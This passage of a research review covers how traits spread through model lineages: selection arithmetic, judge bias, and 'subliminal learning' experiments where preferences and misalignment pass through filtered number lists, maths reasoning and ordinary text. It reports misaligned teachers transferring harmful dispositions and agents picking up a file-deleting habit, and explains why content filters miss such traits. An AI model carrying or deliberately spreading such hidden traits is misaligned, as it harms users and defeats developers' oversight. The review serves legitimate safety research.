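If Δ = 0.405, the odds of the trait rise by a factor of 1.5 per generation. A chooser with this preference picks an answer with the trait over one without it 60% of the time. Few people would notice such a small preference. If the trait starts in 1% of outputs, its odds are 1/99. After ten generations they are 1.5¹⁰ / 99 = 57.7 / 99 ≈ 0.58, which is a share of 0.58 / 1.58 ≈ 37%. The share passes one half in the twelfth generation and reaches 97% in the twentieth.

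Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of this selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback on the first model, with the penalty for differing from that model weighted by 1/t. Because this penalty shrinks with each round, a lineage can undergo the equivalent of increasingly strong preference training without anyone deciding to run it.

The result assumes that each model reproduces the selected data perfectly, and that the rewards have an upper limit and stay the same from one generation to the next. It also assumes that the first model already produces some outputs at or near the top reward, because selection can only keep outputs that a model produces.

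The simple formula also assumes large pools of candidates. With only two candidates, a share x becomes x(1.2 − 0.2x) in the next generation, because the trait gains nothing when both candidates have it or neither does. The 1% trait then reaches only 6% after ten generations. But developers often keep the top-scoring answer instead of making a noisy choice. If the candidates are otherwise equal and a judge always keeps the one with the trait, a rare trait's share nearly doubles every generation, even with two candidates. The factor of 1.5 is therefore an illustration, and real factors could be well above or below it.

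A trait can spread even if selection doesn't target it. In one of Ferbach and colleagues' experiments, a model generated small pictures of ten kinds of object, and a classifier selected those it could identify with the most confidence, whatever they showed. The classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, so the mix of pictures became increasingly uneven over ten rounds.

### How much fresh data holds a trait down

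Fresh data can counteract selection. Suppose that half of every training set is fresh text with the trait at 1%, and the other half is selected output. If the current share is x, selection turns it into 1.5x / (1 + 0.5x), so

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1.5xₜ / (1 + 0.5xₜ).

Setting xₜ₊₁ = xₜ = x gives 0.5x² + 0.2475x − 0.005 = 0, whose positive solution is x ≈ 0.0194, so the trait settles at just under 2%.

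The outcome depends heavily on the share of fresh data, f. While the trait is rare, selection multiplies its frequency by 1.5 and fresh data multiplies it by 1 − f. The trait stays rare only if 1.5 × (1 − f) is below 1, which requires f to exceed one third. With 20% fresh data, the trait settles at 41%, and with 10% at 70%. For a preference that multiplies the odds by s, the threshold is 1 − 1/s, which is 9% for s = 1.1 and 67% for s = 3. This fits an experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), in which a limited amount of real data failed to undo the effect of attackers manipulating the selection.

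Accumulating data protects much less against selection than against random noise. If each generation adds a batch of selected outputs as large as the original dataset, and nobody deletes anything, the trait grows slowly but without limit. It reaches 2.5% after ten generations and about 7% after a hundred.

| Generation | Selected output only | All data kept, selected output added | Half fresh data every time |
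| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 37% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 97% | 3.4% | 1.9% |

The limit of 1.64 doesn't apply to a trait that somebody keeps selecting for, because random errors partly cancel from one batch to the next, whereas a preference shifts the trait in the same direction every time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering for future work.

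Fresh text must also be text that the lineage has not influenced. If the trait has spread to 5% of the fresh half, because users have posted earlier models' answers online, it settles at about 9% instead of 2%. A developer who promises that half of each training set is human must therefore be able to tell real text from synthetic. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) argues that accumulation also requires this ability, which isn't quite right, because a developer can keep everything without labelling any of it.

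### Two parties who choose in turn

In most lineages, more than one party does the selecting. A developer selects what a model trains on, and users decide which of its answers to share, some of which end up in the next training set. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models this as a loop between an *Owner* and a *Public*. Each has a fixed reward and makes the same kind of noisy choice as in Ferbach and colleagues' model. Selected synthetic data eventually far outweigh the original data. The outcome depends on how much the two parties' top-rated outputs overlap.

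- If the two sets are identical, the chain converges on them and everything else shrinks exponentially. With a single shared favourite, the model ends up producing nothing else.
- If the sets overlap in part, only the outputs in both survive. For example, if the developer likes short and medium answers equally and users like medium and long ones, only medium answers remain.
- If the sets don't overlap, the Owner's favourites survive, and among these the ones that the Public likes best.

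Falahati and colleagues interpret the last result as an advantage for whoever chooses first, but this depends on how they set up the loop. In their idealised equations, the Owner's selection alone determines what the next model produces. If both selections shape the training data and the pools are large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e to the power of the Owner's reward and then by e to the power of the Public's. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the outputs with the highest combined reward come to dominate. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1 from the Owner and 0 from the Public, while answer B has 0.9 and 1. The Owner prefers A, but the odds of B over A rise by a factor of e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 every round.

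The paper's own test is inconclusive. It ran the loop with GPT-2, an early language model, and gave the two parties preferences for different sentence lengths. The Public preferred five or six words, and sentences in the chain settled at about four. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one passage and three to four in another, so the result could match the Owner's preference or be a compromise.

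Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility result. If the Owner and the Public have different favourites, no loop of this kind can have all of these properties at once:

- Some outputs that only the Owner favours survive, and so do some that only the Public favours.
- The outcome would be the same if the two parties swapped preferences.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the first model.

The objection about order does not affect this result. Under a combined reward, both kinds of output can survive only if their total rewards are exactly equal, in which case the first model determines their proportions.

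In all three regimes, the end state is the first model's distribution, restricted to the surviving outputs and rescaled. If 90% of the first model's surviving answers have a formal tone, so will 90% of the last model's answers, apart from random variation. A chain of sampling learners, by contrast, loses the influence of its first teacher. Selection therefore doesn't remove a trait that neither party cares about, and it can even make one more common. If a turn of phrase appears in 10% of the first model's answers but in half of those that survive, it ends up in half of the last model's answers. Neither party's preferences would explain the increase, because it comes from a coincidence in the first model's output.

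### Judges related to the models they select

Selection can also remove a trait. If a judge rates it slightly lower, so that its odds fall by a factor of 1.5 per generation, the trait goes from 1% to 0.02% in ten generations. Whether a trait spreads or disappears depends on the judge's preference. In many pipelines, the judge is a language model from the same lineage, or one that learned from the same teacher. If it has inherited the bias the developer wants to remove, its ratings can select for that bias. More rounds of judging then strengthen the bias while raising the average score.

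Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, provide evidence that judges favour related models. They count a judge as related to a student's teacher if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same model family. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then acted as judges, comparing pairs of the students' answers to new questions.

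The *preference leakage score* measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, the score is 28% if each judge gives its own student 64% of the wins and the rival student 36%.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
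| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Within each comparison the students differed only in their teacher, so the judges must have responded to something the students picked up from the teachers' answers. Li and colleagues suggest it was style, format and wording. The bias grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and was strongest on subjective questions. The judges also had trouble recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is related to a student would be a poor safeguard.

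The experiment measured test scores and did not use the ratings to choose training data, so it doesn't show the bias compounding. Still, picking one's own student 64% of the time is a stronger preference than the 60% that raised a trait from 1% to 37% in ten generations, but a preference for a student's overall writing style may not be equally strong for each trait in that style.

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that both judges have the same bias, because the score only measures disagreement between them. Replacing a related judge with one from another company may therefore not remove the bias, since the new judge may share it.

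## Experiments on a single step from teacher to student

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a trait can spread through training data that doesn't visibly show it. A model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers written by another model that preferred owls. The theories above, by contrast, treat a trait as something visible in the data, such as a remark that appears in a certain share of the answers. The owl result means that a developer can't always stop a trait from spreading by deleting the answers that show it. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

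### How a preference for owls passes through numbers

The teacher and student start as the same model. To make the teacher, the researchers either fine-tune a copy on examples of the trait or put an instruction in its *system prompt*, a text that the model reads before the user's message. For example, they might tell the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers. Typically, it receives five three-digit numbers and a request for up to ten more. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.

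The student is a fresh copy of the original model. It trains on the remaining requests and replies, without the instruction about owls. The researchers then ask it what its favourite animal is, wording the question in many ways.

When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite mentioned that animal or tree 12% of the time. This second student is the important control, because training on thousands of number lists could change what a model says about animals regardless of which teacher wrote them.

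Harmful dispositions passed in the same way. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it *misaligned* beyond code, so that it gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as a teacher, and the student still became misaligned after they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its training data.

In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning for maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was harmless and led to the correct answer. Here too, the student became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Teachers also passed on preferences through computer code. Many developers follow much the same procedure when they collect correct solutions from a strong model.

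To check whether the filters had let something through, Cloud and colleagues read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because training on thousands of examples can pick up a pattern too faint for any reader to notice. Using a different student model was a better test. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the lists had contained a hint that simply meant "owl", Qwen should have been able to learn from it too.

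Favourite animals are simple traits, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead. Its teacher had learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words with 95.2% accuracy. A student trained on that teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the training strengthened an existing skill rather than creating a new one.

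### Why imitating unrelated outputs can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. The teacher first takes a small step of gradient descent towards some trait. If the student then takes one sufficiently small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways.

The main idea of the proof is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output when each weight changes slightly, for the inputs in the student's training data. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference with a learning rate η (the size of its training steps), its step is

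step = η JᵀJΔ.

To see whether this step goes the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

Δ · step = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is a square, so it can't be negative, whatever the inputs. The teacher's step Δ pointed in the direction that lowers its error on the trait, so a student step that overlaps with Δ lowers that error too, even if the student trains only on numbers.

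A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its liking for owls is a, and its tendency to write a particular number is a + b. Both weights start at zero in both teacher and student. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a to 0.1, which also raises its number tendency to 0.1. The student is then trained to match only the number tendency. Because both weights affect that tendency equally, gradient descent raises each to 0.05, giving the student half of the teacher's liking for owls.

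In a different network, the number tendency might be b − a. Matching the same value of 0.1 would then raise b to 0.05 and lower a to −0.05, so this student's preference for owls would fall. When the teacher and student start from unrelated weights, training can raise or lower the preference, and the theorem does not cover this case.

The theorem allows the overlap to be zero, which can happen if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the training inputs. It also covers only a single step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses. Over many steps, the slopes in J change. A teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but a student then has more ways to reproduce its outputs without making the same changes. For long training runs, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) states the condition that the total push towards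 the trait must exceed the accumulated noise. This condition is correct but of little predictive use, because nobody can check it before the run.

There is a larger gap between the theorem and the best-known experiment, in which the teacher likes owls because of its system prompt. That teacher has exactly the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and the theorem does not apply. The proof covers only teachers that acquired the trait by training. Extending it to prompted teachers would require showing that some small change in weights has the same effect as the prompt.

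Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained a student without using the outputs that stand for digits or any pictures of handwritten digits, and it still learned from its teacher to classify digits. So the effect doesn't depend on language, though a small classifier can't show how large it will be in a language model.

### What in the numbers carries the trait

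According to the *token entanglement* account, certain numbers are tied to certain animals inside the model. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) argue in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some tokens must share directions because a language model represents tens of thousands of tokens with only a few thousand dimensions. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also raises the probability of, say, "087". An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would also become more likely to say "owl".

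Zur and colleagues ran their test with prompts alone, without any training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with seven for training on numbers. They also found that each animal's entangled numbers appeared more often in data from the teacher that favoured that animal. But when they stopped the teacher from writing improbable tokens, which should remove most entangled numbers, the success rate fell only from 60% to about 28%.

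Cloud and colleagues found that transfer fell drastically when they shuffled the numbers between replies, which suggests that individual numbers don't carry the whole signal and that their order matters too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the effect of number frequencies in small models. They replaced every number in a neutral model's lists with a random draw that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number first in a list. These lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models, so the importance of the frequencies seems to depend on the model.

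The geometric part of the account is also doubtful. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions hardly overlap, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't by itself force "owl" and "087" together. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between two tokens can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own test. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) places the overlap among the model's internal features instead of its output tokens. In toy models, suppressing this overlap also suppressed transfer, but in a real model the number data didn't activate animal features more often than control data did. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that entanglement helps pass on a preference through number lists but isn't the main cause.

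Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal at particular positions in the lists. At most positions, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same next number. The researchers call the few positions where the two teachers would write different numbers *divergence tokens*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that excluding these positions from the student's training eliminates the effect. Schrodi's group also found that students still acquired the preference when trained only on numbers not entangled with the animal, which is hard to reconcile with entanglement as the main cause.

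These findings concern where the signal is in the data. They don't explain why matching a few unusual numbers makes a student like owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. While a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *steering vector* is a fixed list that, when added to these activations, pushes the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed one for each teacher:

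v = average over prompts x of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)],

where h stands for the activations. In their account, the instruction to love cats works roughly like adding v. That shifts the teacher's answers about animals, but also its choice of numbers, in ways peculiar to that model. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers ends up adding a similar vector, and the vector has the same effect on its answers about animals.

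Blank and colleagues tested both halves of this by intervention:

- They kept the trait instruction but removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost nothing.
- They dropped the instruction and added v instead. Students acquired the preference.
- They undid the corresponding shift in a trained student, which removed more than half of the trait.

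The account also predicts which traits pass to students. For four of 16 animals in Qwen, adding v never made the original model prefer the animal, and students did not acquire these preferences either. Students learned to imitate even random vectors, but this did not recognisably change their opinions because the vectors had no meaning.

This account is the best tested, and it roughly closes the theorem's gap for prompted teachers, because a small change in weights can add a fixed vector. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete, since a single vector doesn't reproduce the whole preference in Qwen. Which traits pass may also depend on something simpler, the strength of the teacher's own preference. Tang and colleagues found a strong correlation between steering and transfer in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after controlling for that strength.

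### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments trained the student by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,000.

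Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of this method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists per animal at many ranks. For most animals, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked in the middle and fell again at high ranks. The peak was at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. If this held generally, the effect would matter little to developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights.

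Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the inverted U to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell as the rank increased, with no initial rise. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% with full fine-tuning.

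They then increased the data. With 500,000 different lists, the student acquired the preference at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating lists was a poor substitute for adding new ones. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model with many adjustable weights can memorise a small set of lists one by one, but that as the set grows, it becomes simpler to learn the liking for cats that produced them all. In line with this, penalties that keep the student's weights close to their starting point made transfer stronger, although one might expect them to weaken it.

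Other work also contradicts the claim that the effect needs LoRA. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on number lists changed both a Qwen model's answers and the images it was made to produce. The log-probability of the answer with the trait rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, or factors of about 48 and 31 in probability. The inverted U is easy to reproduce under some settings, and the AI research agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found it too. They restored transfer at rank 128, where it had failed, by training only the model's early layers.

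Papers have also disagreed about whether transfer requires a particular training algorithm, and most have found that it doesn't. Blank and colleagues found that it required an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Nief and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues all obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, though Feng and colleagues needed a much larger learning rate and more distinct lists. The number lists that Blank and colleagues released also have the fixed-seed flaw that Liu and Han described, but Feng and colleagues reached similar conclusions with fresh lists.

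The effect is not just an artefact of LoRA, but the low-rank studies showed how much it depends on the set-up. At each rank, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while the student still wrote coherently. Their results show what a set of lists can pass on under favourable settings, and a developer using other settings might see much less transfer.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends strongly on whether the student has the same system prompt in training and in testing. This finding still stands, but Feng and colleagues didn't test it, because they kept Qwen's default prompt in both. One student was trained with that prompt on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt was present and in 13% when there was none. Enabling the learned correction only at the word "Qwen"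 in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. A hidden preference could thus show up in one product and be almost invisible in another that runs the same model with a different prompt. Removing the system prompt wouldn't reliably suppress the preference, because the fixed markers around every message can take over its role.

### What teacher and student must share

Cloud and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the effect occurs only if the teacher and student have the same base model. The one apparent exception in their data was that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version of their paper widened the condition to include "behaviourally matched" base models.

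Blank and colleagues' account explains why the starting model should matter. Two models can both have a direction that means "cats", but that direction may affect their choice of numbers differently. Blank and colleagues tested whether adding a trait's vector to a model helped it predict number lists from a teacher with that trait. It helped when the teacher was the same model, but adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

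Tang and colleagues examined what a teacher and student must share to count as "the same model". Pretraining starts from random initial weights and uses a particular set of texts in a particular order. The Pythia family includes copies of a 160-million-parameter model that differ in only some of these choices. Several released copies that were meant to have different initial weights did not, so Tang and colleagues trained replacements. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them generate numbers, and trained students on these numbers under many combinations of settings. For each student, they trained a control in the same way on numbers from an unbiased model.

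Most of the students with a different starting model learned little or nothing, so an average could easily have hidden the few that did. Tang and colleagues therefore counted *exceedances*, which are students whose probability for the target animal is higher than that of every control student. For example, if the highest of 100 controls gives "bear" a probability of 0.9%, a student that gives it 1.0% is an exceedance. If the teacher's preference had no effect, only about one student in 100 would exceed all 100 controls. To estimate how many exceedances chance would produce in the real data, the researchers shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times.

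| What teacher and student share (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |

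The gains are percentage points of probability for the animal, compared with the matching control. In the last row, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas by chance the count would exceed 586 in only one shuffle out of 20. So transfer does occur between models with different initial weights, but it is far weaker. The median gain falls from 35.3 points to 0.8, and the 0.8 is the median for only the 19% of students that succeeded. The large maximum in the last row is weak evidence about the typical case, because that row covers roughly 26,000 runs, compared with about 6,000 in the first row.

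In OLMo models with a billion parameters, the gap was smaller. The median gain among exceedances was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when they differed in both initial weights and pretraining text. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came from students trained for so long that they got worse at ordinary text, and a developer would probably have stopped earlier. Training barely harmed the OLMo students.

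These results are consistent with the theorem, which says only that shared initial weights are sufficient for transfer, but they contradict the stronger reading that nothing passes without them. The early experiments compared small numbers of models, so they could easily have missed a gain of one or two points. For lineages, the difference in the size of the effect matters more than the fact that some transfer occurs. Conditions for subliminal learning are favourable in a restarted chain, where teacher and student share a base, and unfavourable when a newly pretrained flagship learns from its predecessor's text.

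A model's ability to pass on a trait can also differ from its tendency to pick one up. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students taken from 13 points in the pretraining of each model. They could predict nearly all the variation in transfer by multiplying a number for the teacher by a number for the student and correcting for how close together the two checkpoints were. Some checkpoints were effective teachers but poor students, or the reverse. So even if a model fails to pass a trait to a copy of itself, its data may still pass that trait to other models.

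Sharing a base model seemed to matter much less with soft labels. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, with the student continuing ordinary text, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students with the same base as their teacher had no consistent advantage. But soft labels can give the word "bear" a small probability even though the student never writes it. When the researchers restricted training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained between the 160-million-parameter Pythia teacher and the 410-million-parameter Pythia student. So most of what passed between those two models was an ordinary preference for animal words, which filtering the text couldn't remove. This matters for pipelines that train on soft labels, such as Meta's for Muse Glimmer.

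A teacher's measured preference also doesn't determine how much of that preference it will pass on. In the same soft-label experiments, some teachers were trained to prefer bears using documents that stated the preference at the beginning, and others using documents that stated it at the end. When tested, the two groups showed about equally strong preferences for bears, but the first group passed on much less of the preference.

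### Transfer through ordinary text

Number lists are an extreme case, since few developers train assistants on them. Andrew Draganov and colleagues used a more typical kind of data in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). Their teacher answered everyday instructions from a public dataset, under a system prompt that made it fond of a target such as the United Kingdom. Fixed rules and a language-model judge then removed answers that referred to the target. The judge's instructions identified the target and told it to flag even subtle signs of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive views of Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan also passed between different model families in this way.

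Transfer between families suggests that the filtered answers still contain relevant content, which is a different explanation from the one for numbers. A teacher that admires Catholicism might recommend candles and silence for a restful evening. Thousands of such answers might reveal the preference even though no single one does. In later investigations, Arthur Conmy, Helena Casademunt and others concluded that such traces explain this transfer. According to Feng and colleagues, people and language-model judges can often identify the target by reading the filtered data, and their own results agree with this explanation.

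In a comment below the post on cross-model transfer, a defender of the original interpretation replied that the mechanism may be the same in both cases. Each training example nudges the student in a slightly different direction, and in a biased dataset the nudges add up instead of cancelling out. With numbers, the nudges point towards the trait only for closely related models. With ordinary prose they do so for nearly all models, because words have similar associations in each of them. This is plausible, but it concedes the main point of the objection: by the strict definition of subliminal learning, in which the content has nothing to do with the trait, much of this transfer doesn't qualify. For a developer, the distinction matters because a better filter could in principle remove meaningful traces, whereas a signal that exists only for one model's relatives has no meaning for a filter to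 recognise. (Possible defences have a section of their own.)

A biased selection of text can even pass on a trait that its writers never had. In *logit-linear selection*, which Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, the teacher writes nothing. The researchers take an existing dataset in which each prompt p has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. They then calculate how much a system prompt s, such as "You really love owls", strengthens the teacher's preference for r⁺:

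w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)],

where π is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer. Suppose the log-probabilities are −40 for the preferred answer and −42 for the rejected one, and the owl prompt changes them to −38 and −42.5. The gap grows from 2 to 4.5, so w = 2.5. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student to favour the preferred answers. The student comes to like owls, although neither the subjects of the pairs nor the people who wrote them need have anything to do with owls.

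Feng and colleagues reproduced this with a small OLMo model and several public preference datasets, though not every combination of dataset and settings worked. The selected examples don't show the trait, whereas under the theory of selection a judge could spread a trait only by picking examples that showed it. Checking the chosen answers for a judge's known biases would therefore not be enough.

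The same problem arises with *agents*, models that carry out tasks through tools such as a file system. Agents are trained on records of actions. Researchers who distilled agents have reported that a student can acquire a teacher's destructive habit, such as deleting files, from records of harmless tasks, even with every mention of deletion removed. But a keyword filter doesn't change the order of the teacher's actions or its choice of tools, and either could reveal the habit, so it is unclear whether the habit passed through a hidden signal or through visible behaviour that the keyword list didn't cover.

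## Experiments over many generations

An experiment with one teacher and one student can't show what happens to a trait in later generations. In theory, a restarted chain gradually returns to the base model's prior. If each round of training closes a fraction c of the gap between the base model and the predecessor, a fraction cᵏ of the trait remains after k generations. After ten generations, this is 35% with c = 0.9 and 90% with c = 0.99. A continued chain isn't pulled back towards the base model, so a trait can persist without loss, and small pushes in the same direction every round can add up.

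### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the owl experiment to ten generations and ran three such chains. They made each chain's teacher by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs. Every answer named the owl, even when the question was "Tell me something interesting." The teacher then continued 30,000 short number sequences, and a filter kept only the replies made up entirely of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the base model trained on those replies, then wrote the numbers for the next copy. The teacher was the only model in each chain fine-tuned on text about owls.

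They measured each model in two ways, using the same 20 questions, which all ask for a choice of animal. The behavioural measure is the share of answers that mention an owl. The other measure is an *activation probe*, which shows how far a model's internal state has moved from the base model's in the direction that the teachers moved:

v = average over prompts q of [h(teacher, q) − h(base, q)], scaled to length 1

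score = v · [h(student, q) − h(base, q)]

Here h is the model's activations at one layer. For each chain, v came from the teachers of the other two chains, so the quirks of a chain's own teacher could not raise that chain's score.

| Model | Answers that mention an owl | Probe score at layer 24, as a share of the teacher's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0% | 0 |
| Teacher | 100% | 1 |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 0.71 to 0.80 |
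| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0.56 to 0.58 |

The largest drop came at the first step, but that step isn't comparable with the others because the teachers learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers. The direction v was also defined using the teachers, so any student would tend to score lower than they do.

The owl's share of the answers fell much further than the probe score. The same weakening of the trait could have produced both results, though the trait could also have stopped affecting behaviour while remaining inside the model. An animal has to beat all the others to appear in an answer, so a moderate loss of preference can cause a large loss of mentions. Suppose the base model's log-odds of naming an owl are −6 and the teacher's training adds 9, so that the teacher names an owl 95% of the time. A student with 75% of the teacher's shift has log-odds of 0.75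 and names an owl 68% of the time, while one with 57.5% of the shift does so 30% of the time. These numbers are invented but roughly match the measured ones.

### Slow decay or a floor

From the first generation to the tenth, the probe score falls roughly in proportion to k^(−0.11), where k is the generation. Doubling the length of the chain therefore lowers the score by about 7% (2^(−0.11) ≈ 0.93). Vo and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the first seven generations and predicted scores of 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the last three. They measured 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If the curve held, a model in generation 100 would still have 0.45 of its teacher's score. Halving the score would take a chain more than 500 times as long.

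This curve eventually reaches zero, but ten generations are too few to show whether the trait does. The researchers also fitted two curves to the share of answers that mention an owl in generation t:

- decay to zero: 0.57 × 0.91ᵗ
- decay to a floor: 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73ᵗ

The curves give 22% and 25% at generation ten, and the measured rate is 21.1%. Each chain's rate at that point comes from only 60 answers, and for one chain the 95% interval runs from 7% to 35%. This is far too little data to detect a three-point gap. By generation 20 the curves would give 9% and 23%, so a chain twice as long would be much more informative. The curve with a floor fits slightly better, but the ten points aren't independent evidence because each generation learned from the one before.

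The decay also slows down, which a constant c doesn't predict. On average, the probe kept 95.5% of its score per step up to generation five and 98.5% after that. The chain could still be returning to its prior. If half of a trait shrinks by 20% per generation and the other half by 1%, the whole keeps about 90% in the first step and 97% in the eleventh, because most of what remains by then is the slower-shrinking half. A Bayesian chain with many hypotheses can slow down in the same way.

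### What the probe finds when the model is silent

All models in these chains were trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty one, the students in generation ten didn't mention owls in any of their 180 answers. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers without the prompt, so the questions could bring out the preference. The students' probe score was still positive on every question, at 26% to 29% of the teachers' score.

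Without the default prompt, the first generation already mentioned owls in only two of 180 answers, so the lack of owl mentions did not develop over the generations. Nief and colleagues had found a similar but weaker dependence on the prompt after a single step.

A positive score isn't enough to show that the students still preferred owls, because they also scored positive on a comparison direction taken from the difference between two sets of dolphin prompts. Vo and colleagues therefore tried to produce the preference in the base model. They took the average difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the base model's, and applied it to the base model as a steering vector. With the empty prompt, the base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. Differences taken from two control chains, neither of which had passed on a preference, produced no mentions of owls.

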